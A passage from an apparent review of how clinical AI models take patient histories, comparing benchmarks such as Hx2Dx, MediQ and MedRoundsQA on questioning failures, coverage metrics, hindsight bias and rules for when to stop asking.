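The gathering loss is measured against the complete-case score, so it will be too large if the complete cases are unrealistically easy. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test results in their complete cases may point to the diagnosis by themselves. A biopsy report, for example, can come close to stating the diagnosis. The list of tests is also a clue, because the original doctors ordered some of them only after they had begun to suspect the answer.

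Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured a related problem in American hospital records. Many tests for doctor models use case descriptions written after the diagnosis was known, and the writer may have selected or phrased the facts to fit it. They gave four models different descriptions of the same emergency admissions and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. Average accuracy was 25.4% with the emergency department's triage record and the patient's earlier history, 39.7% with a summary of the kind that such tests use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version did not change the gap.

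Hindsight explains at most part of this difference, because the triage version lacked the account of the current illness that a doctor would take on arrival. A good questioner could have obtained some of the extra facts, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

The same team found that models which could order tests also scored higher when they started from the later descriptions, by 7.2 points with the summaries and 12.5 with the discharge histories. Models that diagnosed straight from the text gained more, at 14.2 and 19.8 points respectively. The two comparisons used partly different models, but they suggest that hindsight helps more when a model cannot gather evidence itself. If that is also true of Hx2Dx, its gathering losses are somewhat inflated. Cases that a model saw in training could also inflate them, if it recognises those cases more easily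 from the full text than from a few answers.

The gains from GLM's transcripts are differences between interactive scores, so an inflated complete-case score can't explain them. It would, however, lower the share of the loss that the transcripts appear to recover. If a fair complete-case score for GPT-6 Luna were 70% instead of 83.9%, its loss would be 22.6 points, and GLM's transcripts would recover 39% of that loss instead of 24%.

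The grading is also generous, because it accepts partly correct diagnoses, which name the right type of disease or mechanism but lack the detail of the reference answer. If only fully correct diagnoses count, GLM's interactive accuracy falls from 54.4% to 36.6% and GPT-6 Luna's from 47.4% to 27.6%. Llama scores 7.7%, Ministral 6.3% and Gemma 6.2%. Ravenda and colleagues defend the looser standard by arguing that a diagnosis of the right type sends the patient to the right specialist and the right tests. That argument is sensible for a system that refers patients, but it would be much less convincing for one that prescribes, because the treatment can depend on exactly which organism or tumour the patient has.

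### Losses that have little to do with asking

Some of the loss may come from the conversation format. Braitsch and colleagues cite Laban and others, who found that language models do worse when instructions arrive over several turns than when they arrive all at once. The models make assumptions early and fail to recover from them. According to *CLIMB* (2026), a test of diagnosing several conditions in one patient, the same work shows that reasoning models deteriorate as much as other models. Ravenda and colleagues passed on GLM's transcripts as conversations, so any such difficulty would have remained after the swap. Rewriting the transcripts as case summaries with the same facts would show how much the format matters.

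A comparison in *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of a loss can be misleading. Clinicians wrote the test's 333 cases, each with a simulated patient, clinical tools such as test orders, and a list of topics the doctor model must ask about. For some models, the researchers also measured accuracy from a written intake summary of the complaint, its severity and duration, and the patient's history and medication.

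GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher when it had to conduct the consultation than when it was given a summary. This does not mean that having to ask is an advantage, because the summary was incomplete and the interactive version let the model order tests. In contrast, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.9% with the summary to 29.4% in the consultation, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%.

Much of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 34.5-point fall seems to have come from something other than poor questioning, perhaps from difficulty managing a long exchange with tools. Its questions covered 87.8% of the topics clinicians required, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.4, but it completed all the required tool steps in only 13.8% of cases, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.4. The model could still have missed other useful facts, since the typical case listed only four required topics.

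Fang and colleagues also tested several strong models missing from Hx2Dx. In the interactive version, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 90.7% accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4%. The cases are too different for a direct comparison with GLM's 54.4%, but scores this high leave little room for a large loss on this kind of case. It is unknown whether the same models would lose 25 points or more on the journal cases, so the Hx2Dx results are good evidence about the seven models tested but weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026.

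### Other transcript swaps

*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) held the diagnostician fixed and varied the questioner. Eleven models questioned simulated patients for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 made every diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.4% when it was given only the chief complaint and 85.2% when it was given the full patient profile. These two scores give the results a floor as well as a target, which Hx2Dx lacks.

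GPT-5 was right 69.2% of the time with GPT-4o's questions, the best in the study, which is 64% of the way from the floor to the target. With questions from HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a model specialised for medicine, GPT-5 was right only 46.4% of the time, or 13% of the way. This gap of nearly 23 points between questioners is much larger than the six points that Liu and colleagues found, partly because the eleven models varied far more in ability.

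The number of facts a model obtained was again a poor guide to diagnostic accuracy, because some facts clearly help much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 elicited the largest share of the information in the profiles, 38.5%, and GPT-5 diagnosed 66.2% of cases correctly from Claude's transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro elicited only 28.8%, but GPT-5 diagnosed 67.2% correctly from Gemini's transcripts. Baichuan-M2, another medical model, elicited 33.8%, more than Gemini, but GPT-5 diagnosed only 57.8% correctly from Baichuan's transcripts.

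Gong and colleagues then reversed this, giving one model's conversations to many diagnosticians. (The questioner is GPT-5-Chat in the paper's text but GPT-4o in a caption.) Better diagnosticians tended to be better questioners, a pattern Liu and colleagues could hardly have detected with three questioners. But models with similar diagnostic skill often differed widely in how well they asked questions, and some medical models were good at diagnosing but poor at questioning.

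In two studies, researchers gave models and human doctors the same transcripts and found that they differed mostly in how they interpreted the information. Tu and colleagues gave Google's AMIE the transcripts of consultations that primary care physicians had held with actors. AMIE diagnosed about as accurately from these as from its own consultations, and more accurately than the physicians had. So the physicians had asked good enough questions to support better diagnoses than the ones they gave. A model graded the diagnoses in this comparison, although its grades broadly agreed with those of specialists in the main study. AMIE also listed ten possible diagnoses while the physicians listed 5.4 on average, which gave AMIE more chances to include the right one. But the longer list can't fully explain AMIE's lead, since specialists also found its first diagnosis more accurate.

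The other study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), used real people's symptoms. It recruited users of Google's Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and some of them reported what a clinician had diagnosed. The researchers took 517 of these conversations and asked both the chatbot and independent clinicians for up to five possible diagnoses. When only one of the two listed the reported diagnosis, it was the chatbot about 2.6 times as often as the clinicians. The clinicians could not ask their own questions, as doctors normally can. They did about as well as the chatbot on conversations where they felt confident, but worse on the rest.

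In the same study, Breda and colleagues randomly assigned users to five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead, and the other four asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going for a minimum number of turns. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average. This is stronger evidence that questioning affects accuracy than a correlation across models would be, because users were assigned at random and the same underlying system interviewed every group. Surprisingly, versions that followed a standard list of history questions reached 77.5% accuracy, while versions free to choose their own questions reached 72.1%. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that freedom to choose helped.

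### Whether Liebig's law holds

If accuracy depends only on the weaker of the two skills, questioning and diagnosis, then all models that diagnose well enough to reach the limit set by a group of transcripts should get the same score on them. Weaker models should score as well on the transcripts as they do on complete cases. If accuracy is instead the product of the two skills, the transcripts should lower every model's complete-case score by the same proportion.

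The Hx2Dx results allow a rough check, using complete-case accuracy as a proxy for diagnostic skill. GPT-6 Luna scored 56.3% on GLM's transcripts, so the highest accuracy those transcripts allow is presumably at least 56.3%. The strict-minimum column below sets this ceiling at exactly 56.3%, because a higher ceiling would only raise predictions that are already too high. The product calculation uses the fraction of its complete-case accuracy that GLM kept when working from its own transcripts, 54.4 ÷ 79.7, or about 68%.

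| Diagnostician reading GLM's transcripts | Product predicts | Actual | Strict minimum predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.3% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.3% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 51.0% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.5% | 48.0% | 56.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.3% | 45.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.6% | 44.9% | 55.1% |

For the stronger models, the strict minimum and the product predict such similar scores that it is hard to tell which fits better. For the three weakest models, the predictions are far apart, and the actual scores are about halfway between them. The strict minimum is 8 to 10 points too high and the product is 7 to 9 points too low, which is more than sampling error would explain.

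One likely reason is that the same cases tend to be easy for both steps. GLM's descriptions of the images probably helped the weak models too. If so, the true pattern is closer to the product than it appears in the table.

The results of Liu and colleagues also count against a strict minimum, since o1-preview did better than the other diagnosticians even on Claude's transcripts, the poorest of the three sets. They also report that accuracy rose clearly with more rounds of questions, but they leave GPT-4o-mini, the weakest diagnostician, out of that statement. This omission fits the law better, because a diagnostician that can't use the answers it already has would gain little from more of them.

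Liebig's law is therefore wrong as a formula. The weaker idea of a ceiling fits all of these experiments, but it doesn't tell a developer which step to improve. Llama gained 24 points from better transcripts, while the physicians in the AMIE study would have gained more by better interpreting the transcripts they already had.

A useful experiment that is still missing would give weaker models' transcripts to a strong diagnostician. Ravenda and colleagues did the reverse, giving the best questioner's transcripts to weaker models. Llama diagnosed 23.6% of cases correctly when it asked its own questions. If GPT-6 Luna also scored about 24% on Llama's transcripts, Llama's questions would look like the main obstacle. If it scored 40%, the transcripts contained many of the facts needed and Llama had failed to use them.

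## How models' questioning goes wrong

Swapping transcripts can show that a model's questions lowered its accuracy, but someone has to read the consultations to find out what was wrong with the questions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, had three general practitioners grade how models interviewed simulated patients in Chinese, using criteria that experts had written for each case. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest for history-taking, with 55.2 out of 100, but did worse than doctors with less than five years' experience. On multiple-choice questions, the models generally beat the doctors. DeepSeek-R1 led both the multiple-choice and written-case parts of the test, but it got no history-taking score because it did not follow the interview instructions well enough to be graded.

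*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, a test of how far accuracy falls when models move from written cases to conversations. Health Tech World's *Researchers design test to evaluate AI's clinical communication skks* reports that the researchers tried four models on 2,000 written cases from primary care and 12 specialties. One AI agent played the patient and another graded the diagnosis, and human experts then judged how well the models had gathered information. The models do well on standard medical examinations but did worse in conversation, according to Harvard Medical School. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar fall on questions from neurosurgery board examinations.

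Part of the gap between examination and conversation scores comes from losing the multiple-choice options, not from having to ask questions. In *MedRoundsQA*, which turns 1,387 examination and journal cases into consultations, removing the options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points before any conversation took place. Moving from a written record to a conversation then lowered the 15 models' accuracy by another 13 to 39 points.

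### Six common failures

An invented patient can illustrate the main ways questioning fails. A man of 62 tells a doctor model that his stomach has hurt for three days. He also takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee, and his stools have been black since yesterday, but he will mention these facts only if the model asks. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, and black stools are a red flag for bleeding, so he should go to hospital at once.

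The most dangerous failure is not asking about red flags. For example, a model might ask a man where his pain is, whether it burns and whether he has vomited. He says that it burns and that he hasn't vomited, and the model suggests an antacid. *MedRoundsQA* examined 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached a wrong diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, which were not limited to red flags, such as whether a patient with heart failure gets breathless lying down. In 40%, the model ended by hedging or talking generally about further tests, even when the patient's answers already supported a diagnosis.

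A model can also use up its questions on a symptom it has already been told about. It asks the man whether the pain stabs or burns, whether it comes in waves and how bad it is out of ten, and never finds out about the bleeding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do this in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Other times, a model asks too little about a known symptom. When o1-preview interviewed a patient with abdominal pain for Li and colleagues, it didn't adequately explore how bad the pain was, whether it spread, or what triggered or relieved it. Those details help to distinguish appendicitis from an inflamed gallbladder. The model checked for vomiting and fever, but didn't ask what the vomit was like or whether the patient had chills. Telling every model to ask fewer questions about known symptoms would therefore be a mistake.

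Vague and bundled questions make it unclear what the patient has answered. If the model asks the man how he has been otherwise, he may just say that he is tired. If it asks about fever, vomiting, black stools and weight loss in one message, he may reply "no fever", and the model may take this to mean he has none of the four.

*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measured vagueness with a simulated patient that asked for a more specific question whenever the model's was too broad. On 50 hospital cases, the share of questions that were specific enough ranged from 50% for InternLM to 94% for QianWen. Many opening questions were vague, but the stronger models soon asked more specific ones after this feedback.

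Bundling is harder to quantify. In MAQuE, a test with almost 3,000 simulated patients, Gong and colleagues penalise it as part of a score for following instructions and staying in the doctor's role. The same score also penalises giving advice or a diagnosis too soon, so bundling may not be the only reason the medical models UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B got only 0.35 and 0.46 out of 1.

Repetition is easier to spot. The man says the pain began on Monday, and four questions later the model asks how long he has had it. In a short consultation, the repeated question may take the place of the one about his stools. *AIPatient Arena* measured repetition with simulated patients based on the hospital records of 437 people, and allowed each model up to 15 questions, one at a time. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B repeated itself in 52.0% of consultations and GPT-5.5 in 1.1%. With a real patient, asking again in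 different words is sometimes useful.

Neglecting past history or medication would also be serious for this patient. The model asks about his pain, diet and stress, and he says he has been eating badly, but it never asks what medicines he takes, so it misses the ibuprofen. In *AIPatient Arena*, models omitted past medical history in 61.8% to 95.2% of consultations and often missed allergies. The patients' average age was 64 and their records came from intensive care, so many probably had long histories. The rate may therefore include consultations in which a model asked about the past but missed part of the answer. Li and colleagues found that o1-preview's interview about abdominal pain also covered past illness, medication and family history incompletely.

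Finally, a model may assume a fact instead of asking. The man says that he takes "something for my knee", and the model records paracetamol, which is much less likely to cause an ulcer. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would ask for clarification when a user was vague, contradicted an earlier statement or used a wrong medical term. In one case, the history recorded seven or eight episodes of diarrhoea, but the user later said three or four a day. Human graders found that the best model, Claude 4 Opus, handled 51% of the 98 clarification cases correctly, and GPT-4o handled 22%. These rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases that several models had failed.

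### Which failures newer models still make

*AIPatient Arena* includes older and newer models from four developers. The table gives the share of consultations with each failure.

| Models, older → newer | Repeated a question | Omitted past history | Left an uncertain answer unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.6 | 16.3% → 5.7% | 63.1% → 65.8% | 93.4% → 97.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 → V4 Pro | 26.2% → 6.3% | 95.2% → 67.2% | 98.0% → 99.1% |
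| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 5.7% → 1.1% | 87.1% → 92.8% | 97.5% → 89.8% |
| Qwen3 → Qwen3.5 | 38.2% → 1.8% | 83.5% → 82.6% | 89.6% → 98.6% |

Repetition fell sharply in all four families. Omission of past history fell substantially only for DeepSeek, and all the models nearly always failed to clear up uncertain answers. Some may have been impossible to clear up, because a simulated patient can't supply a fact missing from its record. GPT-5 also marked the consultations. Clinicians checked the marking process, but a single model's standard for an adequate follow-up question could still affect the whole last column.

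The name of a score can be misleading. GPT-5.5 got 4.99 out of 5 for "medical interview questioning skills", but that score depends on asking clear, focused questions without repetition. It got 2.48 for covering the necessary information.

### How researchers score questioning

Coverage is another name for recall, the share of facts in the case record that the model elicits. Relevance, in its simplest form, is the share of the model's questions that bear on the case:

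relevance = relevant questions ÷ questions asked

Relevance is usually high and doesn't separate models well. In *MedRoundsQA*, relevance was between 90% and 99%, while coverage was between 10% and 37%. A model can keep its relevance near 100% by asking one sensible question after another about the same pain. When Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a list of topics to cover before finishing, its relevance score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, but its coverage fell from 39.5% to 35.0% and its diagnostic accuracy from 51.4% to 48.6%.

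Low coverage can look worse than it is. Gong and colleagues split their cases into facts, about 24 per case on average, and allowed ten rounds of questions. The best coverage was Claude Sonnet 4's 38.5%, which they take as a sign that models diagnose from too little information. But 38.5% of 24 facts is about nine, and Claude asked 9.7 questions on average, so it obtained nearly one fact per question. At that rate, using all ten rounds would yield only about 40%. The simulated patient could reveal up to three facts per answer, so better questions might have obtained more. However, a diagnosis often doesn't need most of the record. GPT-5 diagnosed the most cases correctly from GPT-4o's consultations, which covered only 37.4% of the facts.

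Coverage also depends on how many questions a model asks. DeepSeek-V3 asked about five per consultation and covered 22.6% of the facts, and GPT-5 diagnosed 55.5% of cases correctly from its transcripts. Qwen3-8B, which is nearly 80 times smaller, asked about ten and covered 32.2%, and GPT-5 diagnosed 65.0% correctly from its transcripts. DeepSeek-V3 obtained more facts per question than Qwen3-8B, so its main problem was that it stopped too soon.

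With Gemini 2.5 Pro asking the questions, GPT-5 reached 67.2% after an average of only 6.7 questions. But Gemini generated about 11,300 tokens (pieces of words) per consultation, mostly while reasoning about what to ask, compared with 184 for GPT-4o, so a patient would notice a delay before each question.

A must-ask score counts only the facts that matter most. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, listed up to 12 facts for each diagnosis that doctors typically use to support it or rule it out. They drew on 35,792 real online consultations in China and on clinical guidelines, and clinicians then edited the lists. Separate scores measure how much less important information the model collects and whether it asks questions in the order doctors usually do. The main score combines must-ask coverage with speed:

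must-ask score = (must-ask facts elicited ÷ all must-ask facts) × (20 ÷ turn at which the model diagnoses)

This formula can reward a hasty diagnosis. A model that elicits every must-ask fact and diagnoses at turn 20 scores 1.0, while one that elicits half of them and diagnoses at turn 5 scores 2.0. Real doctors scored 1.785, compared with 0.80 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.79 for GPT-5.1. The doctors' consultations averaged only 13.1 messages between doctor and patient, so much of their lead could come from speed. The doctors also had an advantage because the standard came largely from doctors' own consultations.

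Qiao and colleagues also show how much a model's overall score depends on what the test includes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76 for diagnosis alone, 0.64 once they added requirements for the consultation process, and 0.52 over the full workflow. The full-workflow score also depends on whether the model prescribes safely and adapts the treatment when the patient raises a new constraint, such as cost, so we can't attribute the whole drop to poor questions.

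### How coverage can rise while safety does not

Suppose the record of the man with stomach pain contains ten facts, and the must-ask facts are the ibuprofen and the black stools. A developer tests three versions of a doctor model on his case.

| Version | Facts elicited | Coverage | Must-ask facts | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Site, duration, burning, no vomiting | 40% | 0 of 2 | Antacid at home |
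| Update | The same four, plus no fever, poor appetite, smoking, worse when hungry | 80% | 0 of 2 | Antacid at home |
| Alternative | Site, duration, ibuprofen, black stools | 40% | 2 of 2 | Hospital now |

The update doubles coverage but doesn't make the patient any safer. The alternative has the same coverage as the original but sends him to hospital. All three versions could score 100% for relevance.

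Real test cases have the same weakness. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a 65-year-old farmer who has had several skin cancers comes in with a dry, painful lip. The diagnosis is actinic cheilitis, a precancerous condition caused by sun damage. The record splits into 11 facts, including four about the lip being dry or painful. A model that obtains those four and the man's age and sex has 55% coverage, but it has missed his outdoor work and his previous cancers, the two strongest clues.

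Qiao and colleagues choose the must-ask list for each case according to its correct diagnosis. A list for migraine might therefore leave out how quickly the headache peaked, since that question mainly helps to detect haemorrhage. A model that never asked it would then lose no marks on the migraine cases, which are far more common. For a safety test, it would be better to choose the list according to the complaint, so that the model has to ask everyone with a severe headache how quickly it peaked.

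Scoring can count a good safety question against the model. Liao and colleagues call a question effective if the patient's record contains the answer and ineffective otherwise. A doctor should ask a patient with ordinary indigestion about black stools, and the answer "no" is useful, but the question counts as ineffective if the record doesn't mention stools. GPT-4 scored only 22.5% for effective questions on the hospital cases, but some of the questions counted as ineffective may have been sensible ones like this.

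### How closely coverage and diagnosis are linked

Liao and colleagues found in 2024 that models that elicit more facts do not always diagnose more accurately. On their hospital cases, the Chinese model XingHuo elicited 34.3% of the facts and ChatGPT elicited 31.3%, but XingHuo chose the right diagnosis from a list in 34% of cases, compared with 60% for ChatGPT. On 150 examination cases, the two models elicited almost equal shares of the facts, but XingHuo was right in 15.3% of cases and ChatGPT in 41.3%. The hospital records also contained the diagnosis itself, so eliciting that one fact could help more than eliciting all the others. The share of facts elicited was more closely related to diagnostic accuracy for the stronger models, GPT-4 and QianWen.

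Coverage predicts accuracy even less well in *MedRoundsQA*. Kimi K2.5 elicited only 14% of the record but had the best accuracy in conversation, 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 elicited 30% and was right in 25% of cases. Across all 15 models, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.14 between coverage and accuracy in conversation, which is close to no relationship. Accuracy on the complete written record predicts accuracy in conversation much better, with a correlation of about 0.77.

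In both of these studies, however, each model made its diagnoses from its own transcripts, so its accuracy depended on its diagnostic skill as well as its coverage. Gong and colleagues removed this difference by having GPT-5 make every diagnosis. Across their 11 questioners, the correlation between coverage and accuracy is about 0.80, although ranking by coverage still puts some models, such as Claude and Gemini, in the wrong order for accuracy.

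The contrast suggests that the link is real and that differences in diagnostic skill can hide it. The evidence is limited because there are only 11 models and the two tests differ in other ways. For example, the models in *MedRoundsQA* start with brief notes from the patient's chart. A good questioner probably obtains better facts as well as more of them, so the 0.80 is not the effect of coverage alone.

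Another experiment by Gong and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of facts. They had GPT-4o-mini question the same kind of simulated patient with and without a limit of three facts per answer. The limit reduced coverage from 51.3% to 43.8%, but accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 56.8%, so most of the lost facts evidently made little difference. When the patient also used more varied, everyday language, coverage fell another 4.1 points and accuracy another 4.8. Perhaps vague wording makes a fact less useful even when the model elicits it.

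*AIPatient Arena* reports correlations below 0.13 between any two of its eight scores, including coverage and diagnosis. The comparison pools consultations by all the models, so differences in diagnostic skill could again hide a link. The higher diagnosis scores reported earlier for consultations with enough information don't clearly show a link either, because part of the difference comes from the scoring method, which deducts points when the conversation doesn't support the correct diagnosis.

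In a small comparison in *MedRoundsQA*, three resident physicians and five models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The residents were right in 48% of cases after an average of 7.3 turns, and the models in 27% after 12.3. *MedRoundsQA* reports that the residents asked targeted questions while the models relied on general screening. The residents may also have been better at interpreting the answers. The researchers did not give the residents' transcripts to the models, which would have shown how much of the residents' lead came from their questions.

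A developer can therefore use coverage to find which topics a model neglects, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models. A fixed diagnostician is better for comparing the models' questions, and safety testing still requires a separate count of missed red flags.

### Why medical training has not solved the problem

Training models on medical material has had mixed results for their questioning. Liao and colleagues left medical models out of their comparison because many could not follow the instructions for a long consultation. In Gong and colleagues' test, UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, covered 22.5% of the facts, and GPT-5, working from its transcripts, was right in 54.0% of cases. The general-purpose version of Llama 3.1 8B covered 31.2%, and GPT-5 was right in 61.4%. The models' shared origin makes this comparison useful, but it is only one pair.

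Results for the HuatuoGPT family vary from test to test. Its 7-billion-parameter model had the lowest coverage in Gong and colleagues' test, at 18.7%. In *MedRoundsQA*, a HuatuoGPT model had the highest coverage of all 15 models, at 37.2%. The 72-billion-parameter version in *AIPatient Arena* repeated itself more than any other model but omitted past history least often. Differences in model size and between the tests may each explain some of this variation.

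Baichuan-M2's developers trained it partly in simulated conversations, so it had practice in asking questions as well as answering them. It had the highest coverage of the three medical models in Gong and colleagues' test. Yet GPT-5 made fewer correct diagnoses from Baichuan-M2's transcripts than from those of the general-purpose Llama, even though Llama's coverage was slightly lower.

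## Deciding when to stop asking

After every answer, a doctor model has to choose between asking another question and giving its advice. In principle, it should keep asking as long as the expected benefit of the next answer outweighs the downside of asking. The benefit is the value of the question as defined earlier, which depends on whether the answer could change what the patient should do. The downside is mostly that another question takes up the patient's time and patience, although in an emergency the delay can also do harm.

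A model that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon. Take the 1,000 headache patients of whom 10 have a brain bleed, with a referral threshold of 10%. A sudden onset raises a patient's risk from 1% to 7.5%, and neck pain, with its likelihood ratio of 4.1, raises it to about 4%. Neither answer alone would send anyone to hospital, so each question looks worthless and the model stops. But a patient with both findings has a risk of about 25%, if the findings are independent. A better rule compares stopping now with the best plan for the rest of the consultation:

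V(h) = max { U(h), max_q [ Σₐ P(a | h, q) × V(h, a) − cost(q) ] }

U(h) is the expected result of the best advice the doctor can give from transcript h, and V(h) also includes what further questions could add. The doctor should stop when no further question is expected to improve on U(h). Nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate this for real patients, so developers use substitutes, such as a fixed number of questions or the model's own confidence.

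The model can also hand the patient over to a clinician. In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) include this option and look for the cheapest rule that meets two conditions. The error rate among patients the model diagnoses itself must stay below a limit, and the model must diagnose at least a minimum share of patients. Without the second condition, the model could avoid errors by handing over almost everyone.

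### Why confidence is a poor guide

Many systems stop asking questions once the model is confident enough in a diagnosis. The basic version of *MeDxAgent* (2026), for instance, ends the consultation when the model reports at least 95% confidence.

This rule can fail even if the model's confidence is perfectly accurate. In the original headache example, where 5% of patients have a bleed, a model that only has to choose between "bleed" and "no bleed" can be 95% sure of "no bleed" before it asks anything. It would then stop without asking about onset.

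The rule is worse still if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model is right in 60% of cases and is as likely to reach 95% confidence when it is wrong as when it is right. Then only 60% of the diagnoses that pass the threshold are right. If confidence also rises with every answer, whatever the patient says, the threshold only limits the number of questions.

Google's AMIE came close to this pattern with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) analysed its reasoning in conversations with 98 people before their urgent care appointments in Boston. Between turns, AMIE kept a private list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted these lists and graded them against the final diagnosis, which physicians took from the patient's records eight weeks after the appointment.

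The researchers counted 55 conversations as successful because AMIE's first-choice diagnosis at the end was correct or very close, and the other 43 as unsuccessful. AMIE grew more confident in both groups, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between them. In the successful conversations, its lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate from the first turn and kept improving, while in the unsuccessful ones they were about as accurate at the end as at the start.

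Brodeur and colleagues think this probably reflects premature closure, which doctors are also prone to. But they sorted the conversations by outcome, so the successful ones were almost bound to show more improvement. "Unsuccessful" is also a harsh label, since 33 of those 43 conversations still ended with the right diagnosis somewhere on AMIE's list. The finding about confidence is more useful for deciding when to stop. A confidence threshold would apparently have ended unsuccessful conversations about as readily as successful ones, though with 98 patients the study could have missed a modest difference.

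Wu and Rus evaluated their small diagnostic model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, using hospital records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. The model requested tests one at a time and gave a score for whether to stop. They measured how well this score distinguished wrong diagnoses from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The stop score reached only 0.552. The probability the model gave to its leading diagnosis reached 0.715, and a separate estimator trained to predict the model's errors reached 0.853.

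With its own stopping rule, the model diagnosed every patient in a group of 367 and was wrong 30.8% of the time. With a rule based on the estimator, it diagnosed 78.8% of them, was wrong in 16.9% of those cases, and used fewer than half as many tests. Part of the improvement comes from handing over patients the model would probably have misdiagnosed, which is sensible. But Wu and Rus had already seen these patients' diagnoses during development, and their rule met its targets in only 6 of 20 other splits of the development data. The result shows that a model's errors are partly predictable, but it isn't yet evidence that the rule is safe.

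*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 other ways of estimating confidence as facts accumulate during a consultation. It concludes that medical data worsens the known weaknesses of methods that rely on word probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers.

### MediQ and its successors

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the choice between asking and answering. It converts medical examination questions and 140 skin cases from CRAFT-MD into consultations. The doctor model sees the multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and chief complaint. A simulated patient has the rest of the record as a list of separate facts and answers each of the model's questions with the relevant ones.

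The team's own doctor system starts by writing an assessment of the patient that notes what information might be missing. An abstention module then judges whether the system has enough information to answer. If not, another module writes one question, the system adds the reply to the transcript, and the abstention module checks again. Once the abstention module is confident enough, the system chooses an answer. The researchers tried having the abstention module respond with a yes or no, a number between 0 and 1, or a rating on a five-point scale. The best version used the five-point scale, wrote down its reasons and averaged three attempts.

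Models without this module could choose to ask or answer, and they usually asked no questions. Having the option to ask lowered their accuracy by a relative 11.3% compared with answering immediately from the same opening facts. The table shows two of the models' results on the examination questions.

| Set-up | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening facts, no questions allowed | 45.6% | 58.5% |
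| Free to ask or answer | 42.2% | 55.1% |
| Best abstention module | 50.2% | 60.9% |
| Whole record | 55.8% | 84.7% |

In the paper's headline results, the module raised GPT-3.5's score by 22.3% relative to the free set-up and closed 51.2% of the gap between its scores with only the opening facts and with the whole record. Both figures are slightly higher than the scores in the table imply. Llama 3 70B could make much better use of a full record, but the module closed only about 9% of its gap.

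Further experiments with GPT-3.5 help explain why asking questions lowered its accuracy. When the researchers removed repeated questions and rewrote the conversations as paragraphs, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above its level when the model answered at once. So the patient's answers did contain useful facts, but the model struggled to use them in the form of a conversation. Ravenda and colleagues did not make a comparison like this, and GPT-3.5 is much older than any model they tested.

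The abstention module improved accuracy both by choosing when to stop and by leading to better questions. Requiring more confidence before answering made consultations longer and more accurate, whereas giving every patient the same number of questions eventually lowered accuracy. The module's written reasons made little difference to how well it chose when to stop, but they improved accuracy when the question-writing module received them. In one example, the abstention module noted that the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease, and the next question was about yellow skin and dark urine.

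*KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should look for the specific evidence it is missing instead of rating its own confidence. Its system searches a network of medical facts drawn from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines before deciding whether to ask another question. The paper reports 3.93% higher accuracy than existing abstention methods, with 7.27 fewer turns on average. *CaRT* (2025) trains a separate model to decide when to end the questioning, which worked better on medical cases than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

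*MoBayes* (2026) has a statistical module, rather than the language model, decide when to stop asking. The module tracks the probability of each condition and stops at a threshold that a clinic can set higher for dangerous complaints. This makes the stopping rule visible and adjustable, but if the probabilities are inaccurate, the questioning can still stop too early or too late.

### Evidence that models stop too soon

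Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether five leading models would commit to an answer when they shouldn't. They removed the correct option from 500 questions in MedQA, a standard set of medical examination questions, and the models still chose a wrong option 55–81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. The test uses a broader meaning of premature closure than usual, because no further question to a patient could have made any of the remaining options correct. It shows how strong the models' tendency to answer is, which is only part of the problem in a consultation.

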